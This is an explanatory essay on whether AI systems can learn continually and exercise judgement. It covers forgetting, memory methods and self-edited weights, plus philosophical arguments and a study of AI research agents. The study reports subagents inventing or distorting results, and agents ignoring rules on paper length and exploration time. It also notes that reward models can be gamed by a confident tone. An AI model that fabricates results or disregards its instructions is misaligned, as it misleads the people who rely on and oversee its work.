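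Amodei said nothing fundamental prevents longer contexts. A model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to repeat its calculations, and these take up more of the processor's memory as the text grows. Developers also have to train the model on long inputs. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much less since, and that users find models less reliable when the window is nearly full. Amodei thought models could become less reliable in this way when a company trains them on short contexts and then sells long ones. He gave roughly even odds that, within one to three years, an AI editor would match a human with six months' experience, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

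Patel makes another argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. Amodei answered in the interview that the environments are meant to be varied enough for the model to generalise, as language models did from varied text, rather than to cover every skill. Patel's dilemma is also weaker than it looks. A company that expected on-the-job learning in two years would still want to sell a model that can use a spreadsheet now, and people go to school for years before they learn at work.

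### Memory outside the weights

A long context is the simplest external memory, since the model can read everything in it. With retrieval, which uses less compute, the harness keeps documents or old conversations in a database, searches it when a request comes in and puts the most relevant passages into the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says Claude remembers its users this way, and compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

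Retrieval works well when the request resembles the thing to be remembered, as when someone asks for a client's address. But a request to cut an interview may not retrieve a complaint from March about slow openings, which a human editor would have in mind throughout. Note files have a related weakness, because the model has to select what to write down before anyone can tell what will matter. This is how Claude Code lost the reason for Patel's improvement.

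An AI agent with fixed weights can improve from feedback by keeping notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this on 97 tasks with the language model Mistral Large. The model succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent with a store of past experience, and 17.0 per cent with a store of instructions. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with stored instructions and 5 with stored experience.

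But the improvement was inconsistent. When the researchers counted only tasks that the model solved on all four attempts, all three versions scored 3.1 per cent. The agent with instructions kept 65 per cent of the solutions it had found, compared with 88 per cent for the agent with experience. An employee who had learned a task would repeat it more reliably.

The same model did much better, at 28.9 per cent, when it read notes that a Claude Sonnet model had compiled. So part of the weakness came from Mistral Large's notes, not from the method. This supports Amodei's side of the argument, because note-taking should improve as models do.

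### Astra with and without its own reasoning

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, show how much a model's performance depends on what its harness keeps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, describes two conditions. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses the conversation when it gets too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works before it acts.

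| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two well-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of effort, but the gap is large at every level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort (the bottom row) than with the standard harness at any effort level. TNW also corrects a widespread comparison, which its own coverage had repeated, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had used the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent score and says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

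OpenAI had found the problem in July while investigating Sol's poor score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

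Astra's weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what reaches its context. A model with fixed weights can therefore learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, with little practice. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This is evidence that these systems don't always need far more experience than people do, at least after training.

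The comparison does not show which feature helped, because the adapter both keeps the reasoning and compacts the conversation. OpenAI's test of Sol also reported a single score for both changes. It is also unclear why, with the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none. One possible explanation is that a model that does no private reasoning has to put its thoughts in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

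The experiment also covers very short periods. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, which allows about ten minutes of learning per game. The editor's skill takes months to build, in a job where the rules are vague and change. Even for the games, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

### Why changing the weights destroys old knowledge

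The obvious alternative to notes is to keep training the model while people use it. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when its weights are trained on something new. This can happen even in a network with only two weights.

Suppose the network estimates the price of a café order. It multiplies the number of coffees by one weight and the number of pastries by the other, and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. In the first task, it learns that one coffee costs £3, so the coffee weight rises to 3 and the pastry weight stays at zero. In the second task, the network sees only orders for one coffee and one pastry, which cost £7 together. It predicts £3, which is £4 too low. Because the order contains one of each item, the training algorithm raises both weights by the same amount, 2.

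| | Coffee weight | Pastry weight | Price of a coffee (correct: £3) | Price of both (correct: £7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 3 | 0 | £3 | £3 |
| After the second task | 5 | 2 | £5 | £7 |
| Weights that fit both tasks | 3 | 4 | £3 | £7 |

The network now gets the combined order right but has forgotten the price of a coffee. It could have stored both facts, as the last row shows, but nothing in the second task's data favoured the weights that preserved the old one. A large model has billions of weights, and each contributes to many abilities, so training it on contract law may make it worse at French. Researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks over 35 years ago. According to Transformer, some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more than smaller ones.

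One remedy is to protect the weights that mattered for the old task. In elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, training on a new task B minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value it had after the old task A. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output on the old task depends on that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

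In the café, the price of a coffee depends entirely on the coffee weight, so F is 1 for coffee and 0 for pastry. Training now penalizes changes to the coffee weight but not to the pastry weight. It therefore ends with the weights at 3 and 4, and the network gets both prices right.

The method has trouble when an old fact should change. If the café raises the price of a coffee to £4, the penalty still pulls the weight towards the old price of 3, and with λ = 1 the weight settles at 3.5. A lower λ would bring it closer to 4 but would also leave everything else less protected. The formula doesn't distinguish outdated knowledge from valuable knowledge. In a large network, few weights are also as dispensable as the pastry weight was after the first task. Researchers have nonetheless tried the method on real language models. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey, cites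 work that applies it to Google's Gemma 2.

Replay is a simpler method that mixes old examples with the new ones. If the café's network keeps training on orders for a single coffee during the second task, only the weights 3 and 4 fit all the orders, and training finds them. But developers have to keep the old data and train on it again, which for a language model could mean a sizeable part of the internet. Much research is therefore about which examples to replay and when. One 2026 method, FOREVER, is inspired by the human forgetting curve, according to its title in the bibliography of *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026).

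A third approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones added to the model. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small corrections but would never turn the cookbook into a motorcycle manual.

### How brains avoid the problem

People forget too, but learning the way to a new office does not make them forget the way home. The standard explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995. It holds that the brain has two memory systems because one could not both record new events quickly and find what many events have in common. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, does the first, storing each event in a pattern of neurons that overlaps little with the patterns for other events. The neocortex, the brain's folded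 outer layer, does the second by learning slowly and using the same neurons to represent many things. The hippocampus then replays recent memories, notably during sleep, and the neocortex gradually combines them with older ones.

On this theory, a language model's weights resemble the cortex, and its context window and notes serve part of the hippocampus's function. But deployed systems have no routine way to transfer information from the notes to the weights. A co-writer of the forecast *AI 2027* commented under Patel's essay that companies could do this crudely by training a model further every week, and eventually every day, on data that includes its own experience at work. He gave even odds that this would lead to flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

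Companies have kept the weights fixed for another reason besides forgetting. A model that learned from every user would learn from malicious ones too, as Transformer points out. The company deploying it would have to check it again after each change, or accept that its customers are using a version it hasn't tested.

### What the new training methods achieve

SEAL, a system from MIT, trains a language model on study notes that the model writes itself. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and a training algorithm adjusts a small LoRA add-on to fit them. In the outer loop, the researchers test the updated model and use reinforcement learning to encourage the kinds of notes that led to better answers.

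In the main test, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got about 33 per cent right before any training, and training on the passage itself hardly helped. SEAL's developers, Adam Zweiger and colleagues, reported that the model got 47 per cent right with SEAL. So a model can store new facts in its weights better if it rephrases them first. But when the model used SEAL to learn one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

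Google's Titans design trains part of the network during use. A small memory module changes its own weights whenever it predicts the incoming text badly, while the main model stays fixed. Google's researchers reported that Titans could find facts in inputs of more than two million tokens. Their later paper, Nested Learning, extends the idea to networks whose parts update at many different speeds, similar to the brain's fast and slow memory stores. Their test model, Hope, did somewhat better than standard networks of the same size at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. However, Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and tests on long texts don't show whether a system can keep improving at a job for months.

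Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, directly compared updating a model's weights with learning within its context. Their system lets an agent work through a stream of situations that it meets only once each, as in real life, and trains its weights in the background on stored records of what happened. On an adversarial task, the weight updates carried over better to later situations and caused less forgetting than learning within the context did. Replaying the stored records was crucial for learning from so few examples. This is the most relevant comparison for the dispute between Patel and Amodei, and the result favours Patel's view that notes and contexts lose something. But it comes from a single task, so it cannot show how often that happens.

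### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported a stranger method, in which a language model changes weights by writing code, without any training. They gave Astra access to the roughly 800 million weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra traced a fault to two layers and changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

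The fault was that the small model tended to repeat itself. Before the edit, 93 per cent of its answers ran to the length limit, and afterwards 33.1 per cent did, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). The edit repaired this fault but taught the model nothing new. When the researchers tried the method on a different model that rarely got stuck, its mathematics did not improve significantly, because ordinary algebra mistakes had no single cause that an edit could remove. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, told Hindustan Times in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably make such edits only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

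Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, went further and had a model edit itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems. They also gave it a programming session in which it could read and change its own weights, but all the usual training tools were blocked. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. In the main experiment, the researchers' software then tested the edit once on problems set aside for testing, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

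Across eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting throughout the network and raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. As in the MIT experiment, much of the gain came from reaching an answer more often. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer.

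Fan and colleagues write correctly that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, and a new edit replaced the previous one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) makes this point and adds that the first edit the model submitted gained only half a point, which was not statistically significant. So the experiment produced two good edits, of 6.6 and 4.0 points, but no evidence that a model can add the second to the first, which is the most important limitation for continual learning. The self-improvement results also come from one family of models and from mathematics alone, and by late November nobody appeared to have replicated them independently.

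Another experiment tested diagnosis more strictly. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers, after which the copy could not solve any problems. The intact model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values. The copy then solved 33 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks because they either made no edits or added random noise that broke them.

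Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, give reason to doubt that a successful edit requires such understanding. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself while an outer program tested each edit and kept the ones that helped. The best version raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent. Yet the model's explanations for its edits were often nonsense. One read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." In a version of the experiment with smaller gains, randomly generated edits did as well as the model's own on the school problems, with 32.8 per cent against 31.9, but worse on harder mathematics.

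Ling and colleagues also let some models edit their weights repeatedly, each time starting from the weights they had just changed. The best models rose from about 7 to 32 per cent on the harder test over many rounds, but typical runs made little further progress. Gains can therefore accumulate, though mostly by luck and because a program discards the failures. These gains were in scores on one type of problem, and none of the experiments required a model to store something that had happened to it.

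### What would count as solved

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. But in November 2026 Fan and colleagues still described a language model as something developers train once and then freeze. In December 2025 Patel wrote that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

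Patel's standard is that after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. This is a good standard because it refers to a job rather than a mechanism, but it needs a few additions to work as a test. The job should be one the developer did not prepare the system for. Testers should check the system's old skills as well as its new ones. They should also change some facts during the test, such as the price of coffee, to check that the system stops relying on outdated information.

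They should also test a fresh copy of the same system as a control, giving it all the notes the experienced one has written. If the fresh copy does equally well, the notes contain everything the system learned, and Brockman was right that where the memory sits is a detail. If the experienced system does better, it has learned something it could not write down. If neither has improved since the first week, the problem remains unsolved, however much they can recall.

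By this standard, remembering facts is already an engineering problem. Retrieval and notes work, they fail in understandable ways, and better models write better notes. Whether getting better at a job is also an engineering problem is less settled. Astra's results show rapid learning over minutes, and CLaaS and SEAL show that training during use can store something useful. But no published result shows a system improving steadily for months at varied work, so Khoja and Hiscott's estimate that one ordinary breakthrough is needed is still a guess. The lack of such a result does not make the gap a difference in kind. Every obstacle so far has a partial remedy that researchers know how to study, and the parts of the brain's solution that are understood have rough counterparts in machines.

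### Whether memory needs a body

None of these obstacles has to do with having a body. New lessons interfere with old ones even in a network that prices coffee. Long contexts take up processor memory, and the risk from malicious users would be the same for a robot. A robot with fixed weights and no notes would not remember a broken stair from one day to the next.

A saxophone student and a video editor both learn by trying something, seeing or hearing the result and trying again, and Astra did that in games without a body. Patel's saxophone example might suggest that continual learning is more than an engineering problem, since nobody learns an instrument by reading. But the example is persuasive partly because playing depends on lips, breath and fingers, which are especially hard to teach in writing, and the jobs he actually wanted done were choosing clips and rewriting transcripts.

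Cases of brain damage support the same conclusion. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events, although their senses, muscles and contact with the world remain intact. A body is therefore not enough for this kind of memory. The cases cannot show that a body is unnecessary, but they do show that the problem lies in how the brain stores experience rather than in how the person gets it. Fan and colleagues think robots may benefit most from models that rewrite themselves, since a robot constantly meets situations its training did not cover. They see this as a reason for systems with bodies to have continual learning, but they don't treat a body as a requirement for it.

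Greenblatt named the obstacle that comes closest to being deeper than an engineering problem, the difficulty of telling whether one's own work went well. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a program could mark every answer, so a model could discard a bad edit of its weights. Nobody can mark a cut of an interview that way, and a system that cannot tell a good cut from a dull one will store its mistakes along with its successes.

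## Can judgement be trained, or does it depend on having something at stake?

Judgement means choosing well when there is no rule to follow or answer to check against. For example, an editor cutting a two-hour interview down to twenty minutes has to notice that an offhand remark near the end is the best part, decide whether to keep a dull passage that the guest cares about, and admit that she can't tell whether a joke works. She also has to choose which interviews are worth editing, and decide when to stop or ask the host.

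Testers can test these abilities separately. To test whether a system picks out what is relevant, they can hide one important fact among many trivial ones and check whether that fact changes what the system does. To test how it weighs goals, they can give it two conflicting instructions and compare its compromise with those of experienced people. They can test whether its confidence matches its accuracy by asking for a probability with each answer and comparing those probabilities with how often it is right. Experts can rate the problems it proposes to work on, without being told who proposed them. To test whether it stops or asks when it should, testers can give it a budget and some jobs that nobody could finish without asking the user a question. Burnell and colleagues' framework puts some of these abilities under metacognition.

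Some philosophers think that a machine of the present kind cannot have judgement, however it scores, because nothing matters to it. Their case has four premises:

1. What is relevant in a situation depends on an open-ended background of knowledge that no list of rules can capture.
2. People manage anyway because a situation strikes them from the start as mattering in certain ways.
3. Things can matter only to a being that cares how they turn out.
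4. Computers don't care how anything turns out.

Hubert Dreyfus argued for the first two, and John Haugeland for the last two. Brian Cantwell Smith reached a similar conclusion by appealing to a commitment to the truth.

### The robot, the battery and the bomb

Dennett explains the problem of relevance in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but didn't work out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out too. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, then starts to work out how many times the wheels will turn, and the bomb goes off. The third robot can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It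 sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

Philosophers call this the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term for a narrower difficulty in logic, that a program has to state what each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 statements like the one about the walls. Dennett means the wider problem, which *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes as explaining, without magic, how a system acts on whatever is relevant in its context.

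Dennett thinks the frame problem faces people as well as machines, so it doesn't count against machines in particular, and he credits AI researchers with discovering it. To make a midnight snack, he has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that opening the fridge won't cause a nuclear disaster. His brain selects the few relevant facts quickly enough to be useful, without his going through them all one by one.

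According to Wheeler, the Berkeley philosopher Dreyfus instead traced the problem partly to researchers' assumption that intelligent behaviour works by consulting internal representations of the world. Dreyfus thought that experts mostly act without consulting them. A practised driver slows before a wet bend without recalling a rule about speed and grip, because the bend already looks like one to slow down for. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. If he is right, the driver never has to search for what is relevant, because she doesn't start with a set of neutral facts and add relevance to them.

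*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), a long rebuttal of Dreyfus's early work by Seymour Papert of MIT, has a section on which of Dreyfus's claims are empirical and which are a priori. That is still a good way to assess them. His empirical claim, that programs reasoning from hand-written rules would not achieve common sense, has held up well, but it doesn't apply directly to language models. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two early visions of AI, one that represented the world in symbols and another that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Language models descend from the second. They don't search a list of implications, because training has already made the relevant ones likely to come up. A current model asked about the first robot's plan will probably mention the bomb, though it may be repeating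 Dennett, whose example was probably in its training data.

Dreyfus thought his criticism also applied to learning networks. He argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had needs, desires and a body much like theirs, because these determine which similarities count. Language models complicate this view, because they have learned a great deal about what counts from text written by people who have needs. A model doesn't have to fear fire to learn that a burning pan matters more than the colour of the kitchen. It is still an open question whether a sense of relevance learned from text works in situations that nobody has written about.

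### What Haugeland and Smith ask for

Haugeland's best-known remark is that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's course notes, *The Prospects for AI*, give the examples that lead up to it. One is the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but anyone who knows about raincoats knows it means the raincoat. Another is a story about Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, the rope comes loose, and he falls backwards, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having returned it there. To get the joke, a reader has to keep the whole situation in mind.

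Language models can now do both of these things, so at least that much of understanding was a missing function. But at the third level, Haugeland thought, some things make sense only to someone with a self that experience can enlarge or diminish, and computers have no such self. A model can explain why a public humiliation hurts, but Haugeland would say it is repeating what others have understood, and no exam question could prove him wrong.

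In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgment from reckoning. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, whether they are learning systems or older, rule-based ones. Judgment, as the University of Toronto summarises the book, is "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". More computing power would not give machines judgment, according to Philosophy Now's article on the book, because the barrier is in how algorithms engage with the world. A doctor with judgment is committed to the patient, not the chart, so she doubts the numbers when the patient looks far sicker than they suggest. Smith thinks a system that only reckons has nothing beyond the numbers to be committed to.

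The word "dispassionate" matters here because having something at stake often makes judgement worse. Judges withdraw from cases involving companies they own shares in, and surgeons avoid operating on their own children. So the argument is stronger if "stakes" means caring about getting things right than if it means having something to lose.

People who care about their work reread it, get suspicious when a result is too good, and keep going when they could hand it in. If caring consists of such habits, a developer can try to train them. If caring is something more, a system could judge as well as anyone without it, and could still be AGI under any definition based only on performance. The best reply available to Haugeland and Smith is that trained habits will fail in situations unlike the training, whereas someone who really cares will improvise. Experiments can provide evidence for or against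 that prediction.

### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

A separate claim is that human judgement depends on signals from the body. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area behind the lower forehead. Such patients can have normal intelligence and still make ruinous decisions about money and people. His somatic marker hypothesis is that the brain learns to associate situations with the bodily reactions that once went with them, and that these associations steer choices when similar situations come up. *Unconscious knowledge* compares this to the everyday idea of a gut feeling. On this hypothesis, the damaged area is where the brain learns and stores the associations.

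Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. A player draws cards from four decks without knowing how they differ. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes the design.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
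| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid the bad decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not sweat in this way and kept drawing from the bad decks, in some cases even after they could say which ones were bad. Bechara's team concluded that the body's warning guides good choices before conscious knowledge does.

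Tiago Maia and James McClelland disputed this in 2004. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, they thought Bechara's team had underestimated what players knew because it had asked vague, open-ended questions. In their own questionnaire, players rated each deck, gave reasons, and estimated its average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and many could do so before they started choosing well. Explaining their success therefore didn't require an unconscious signal. The sweating may still influence choices, but the task can't establish that it does.

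*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* mentions two further objections: it is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices, and healthy players' strategies vary a lot. Many healthy players like deck B, for example, where losses are rare but huge. Defenders reply that brain imaging and drug studies also support the hypothesis, and that Damasio never said markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the hypothesis as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, on which emotional feelings come from changes in the body, and calls the evidence against an important role for the body in producing emotions "rather overwhelming".

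Even if Damasio is right, his theory has limited consequences for machines, because it includes an "as-if body loop". Once the brain has learned an association, it usually bypasses the body and reacts as if the bodily change had happened. On this account, people need a body to acquire their markers but usually not to use them.

A program can store something that does a similar job. Suppose it keeps an estimated value *V* for each deck, starting at zero, and after every card applies the rule

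*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (result − *V*)

If deck B's only loss comes on the tenth card, nine wins of $100 raise its value to about 61, and the tenth card, a net loss of $1,150, lowers it to about −60. Deck D, with its loss in the same place, ends at about +8. The program now chooses deck D, though one card earlier it would have chosen deck B, as many people do. It makes this switch without sweat glands or any concern for money. However, someone had to program it to count money, and in most situations that call for judgement, nobody knows what to count.

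### What to reward when nobody can check the answer

The functional reply to Haugeland and Smith is that people get their judgement from examples, outcomes and feedback, and that machines can too. A junior editor watches good cuts, sees where viewers stop watching, and hears from the host what went wrong. Language model training already uses all three.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, which is easy to supply for a computer program that either passes its tests or fails them. Calibration, or knowing how likely one is to be right, is almost as easy to reward if the true answer is available. Take a model that gets 70 per cent of a certain kind of question right. If it earns a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, it has no reason ever to admit doubt. But suppose it must state a probability *p* with each answer and pays a penalty of

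(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Claiming certainty then costs it 0.30 on average, saying 70 per cent costs 0.21, and no other number costs less. Honest doubt is now the best policy for a system with nothing at stake. Training can also do damage. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and worse after the training that followed.

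No such formula exists for a good cut of an interview. The usual substitute is to show people pairs of outputs, ask which they prefer, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output a score *r* so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer cut A to cut B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 points higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. But the scores reflect what raters liked at a glance, and a model can often raise them with a confident tone or surface polish without improving the work.

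The verdict on a research project may also come too late, since it can take years to find out whether the project was worthwhile. A single verdict is also little evidence of which of the project's many decisions were good. Experts disagree, too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. A model could still learn from verdicts this noisy, given enough of them, because random errors average out, though biases that reviewers share would remain.

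Scientists who care about their questions get the same late and noisy feedback, but they have the advantage that they can judge their own work as they go. The functional reply therefore holds only if a machine can do this too.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues looked for that ability by giving AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. The papers' authors graded the agents' work. One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when new data make a certain kind of model less accurate. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, access to the open web, and several AI reviewers to consult.

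The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers had to step in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

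One failure concerns relevance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later called the most damaging, such as the agent's use of hand-picked personality traits, but listed them among many small complaints. The agents gave every complaint about the same weight. They fixed minor points, added caveats, and left the experiments much as they were. Like Dennett's first robot, they had the crucial fact but did not act on its importance. Of all the results, this one best supports Dreyfus. But training could also explain it, since today's methods mostly reward passing a check, and a list of complaints looks like a list of checks. Developers could test that explanation by training a model to predict, from past reviews, which fault led to a paper's rejection. Until someone does, this failure is only weak evidence for either side.

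The agents' use of time and money points more clearly to training. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. When the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Stopping early could suggest that the first two agents didn't care, but a lack of stakes would not explain why they spent too little and the third spent too much. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour. The models learned from texts by people, who can't reread a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The restarts also kept the third agent working, as one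 might expect caring to do, but its paper had most of the same faults.

The agents also failed to start afresh. In the detector project, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that signals from inside the model were no help, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap". It could have handed the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it didn't. The instructions may partly explain this, because they demanded a paper and did not allow the agent to give up. Having something at stake doesn't prevent this failure in people, who often cling to a bad project because they have invested so much in it. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause, suggesting a lack of creativity, short-sightedness, or being locked into an early belief. A developer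 could try to train against each of these, though nobody has shown that it would work.

Ignored instructions may be the easiest failure to explain. Early in the run, the agents acknowledged rules about paper length and time for exploration, then disregarded them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to compaction, the process by which Claude Code lost the reason for Patel's improvement. If they are right, this is a memory problem, and an agent that cared deeply would have it too.

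Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers more appealing, which goes against what Smith's theory might suggest. In the personality project, the agent tested a rival method that overturned its main claim, and reported this. Subagents invented or distorted results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Seven of eleven experts surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick. Giving up an attractive claim because the evidence contradicts it is close to what Smith means by commitment to the world, or at least looks the same from outside. Human scientists cherry-pick partly because their careers are at stake, so having no career to protect may even have helped the agents.

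The agents had some ability to assess their own work. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their internal reviewer never accepted a paper, although it usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave a "reject". Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as a gap between producing research and judging it, and suggest that a reliable AI judge could supply the missing reward for reinforcement learning. They admit that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The obvious next step is to test the reviewer on good papers. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight, which suggests that an unreliable judge would do harm.

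All of this evidence comes from two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra. In the pilots, models without extended reasoning wrote worse and read less deeply, so at least some of what looked like poor judgement improved with more computation. None of the runs varied what the model had at stake. A direct test would compare two systems with the same training, only one of which had something to lose. The closest existing work is research on machines that regulate their own bodies.

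### How often researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says that the company's systems can now, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It calls such a system a research intern. Its figures come from everyday use rather than a staged test. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over the previous six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

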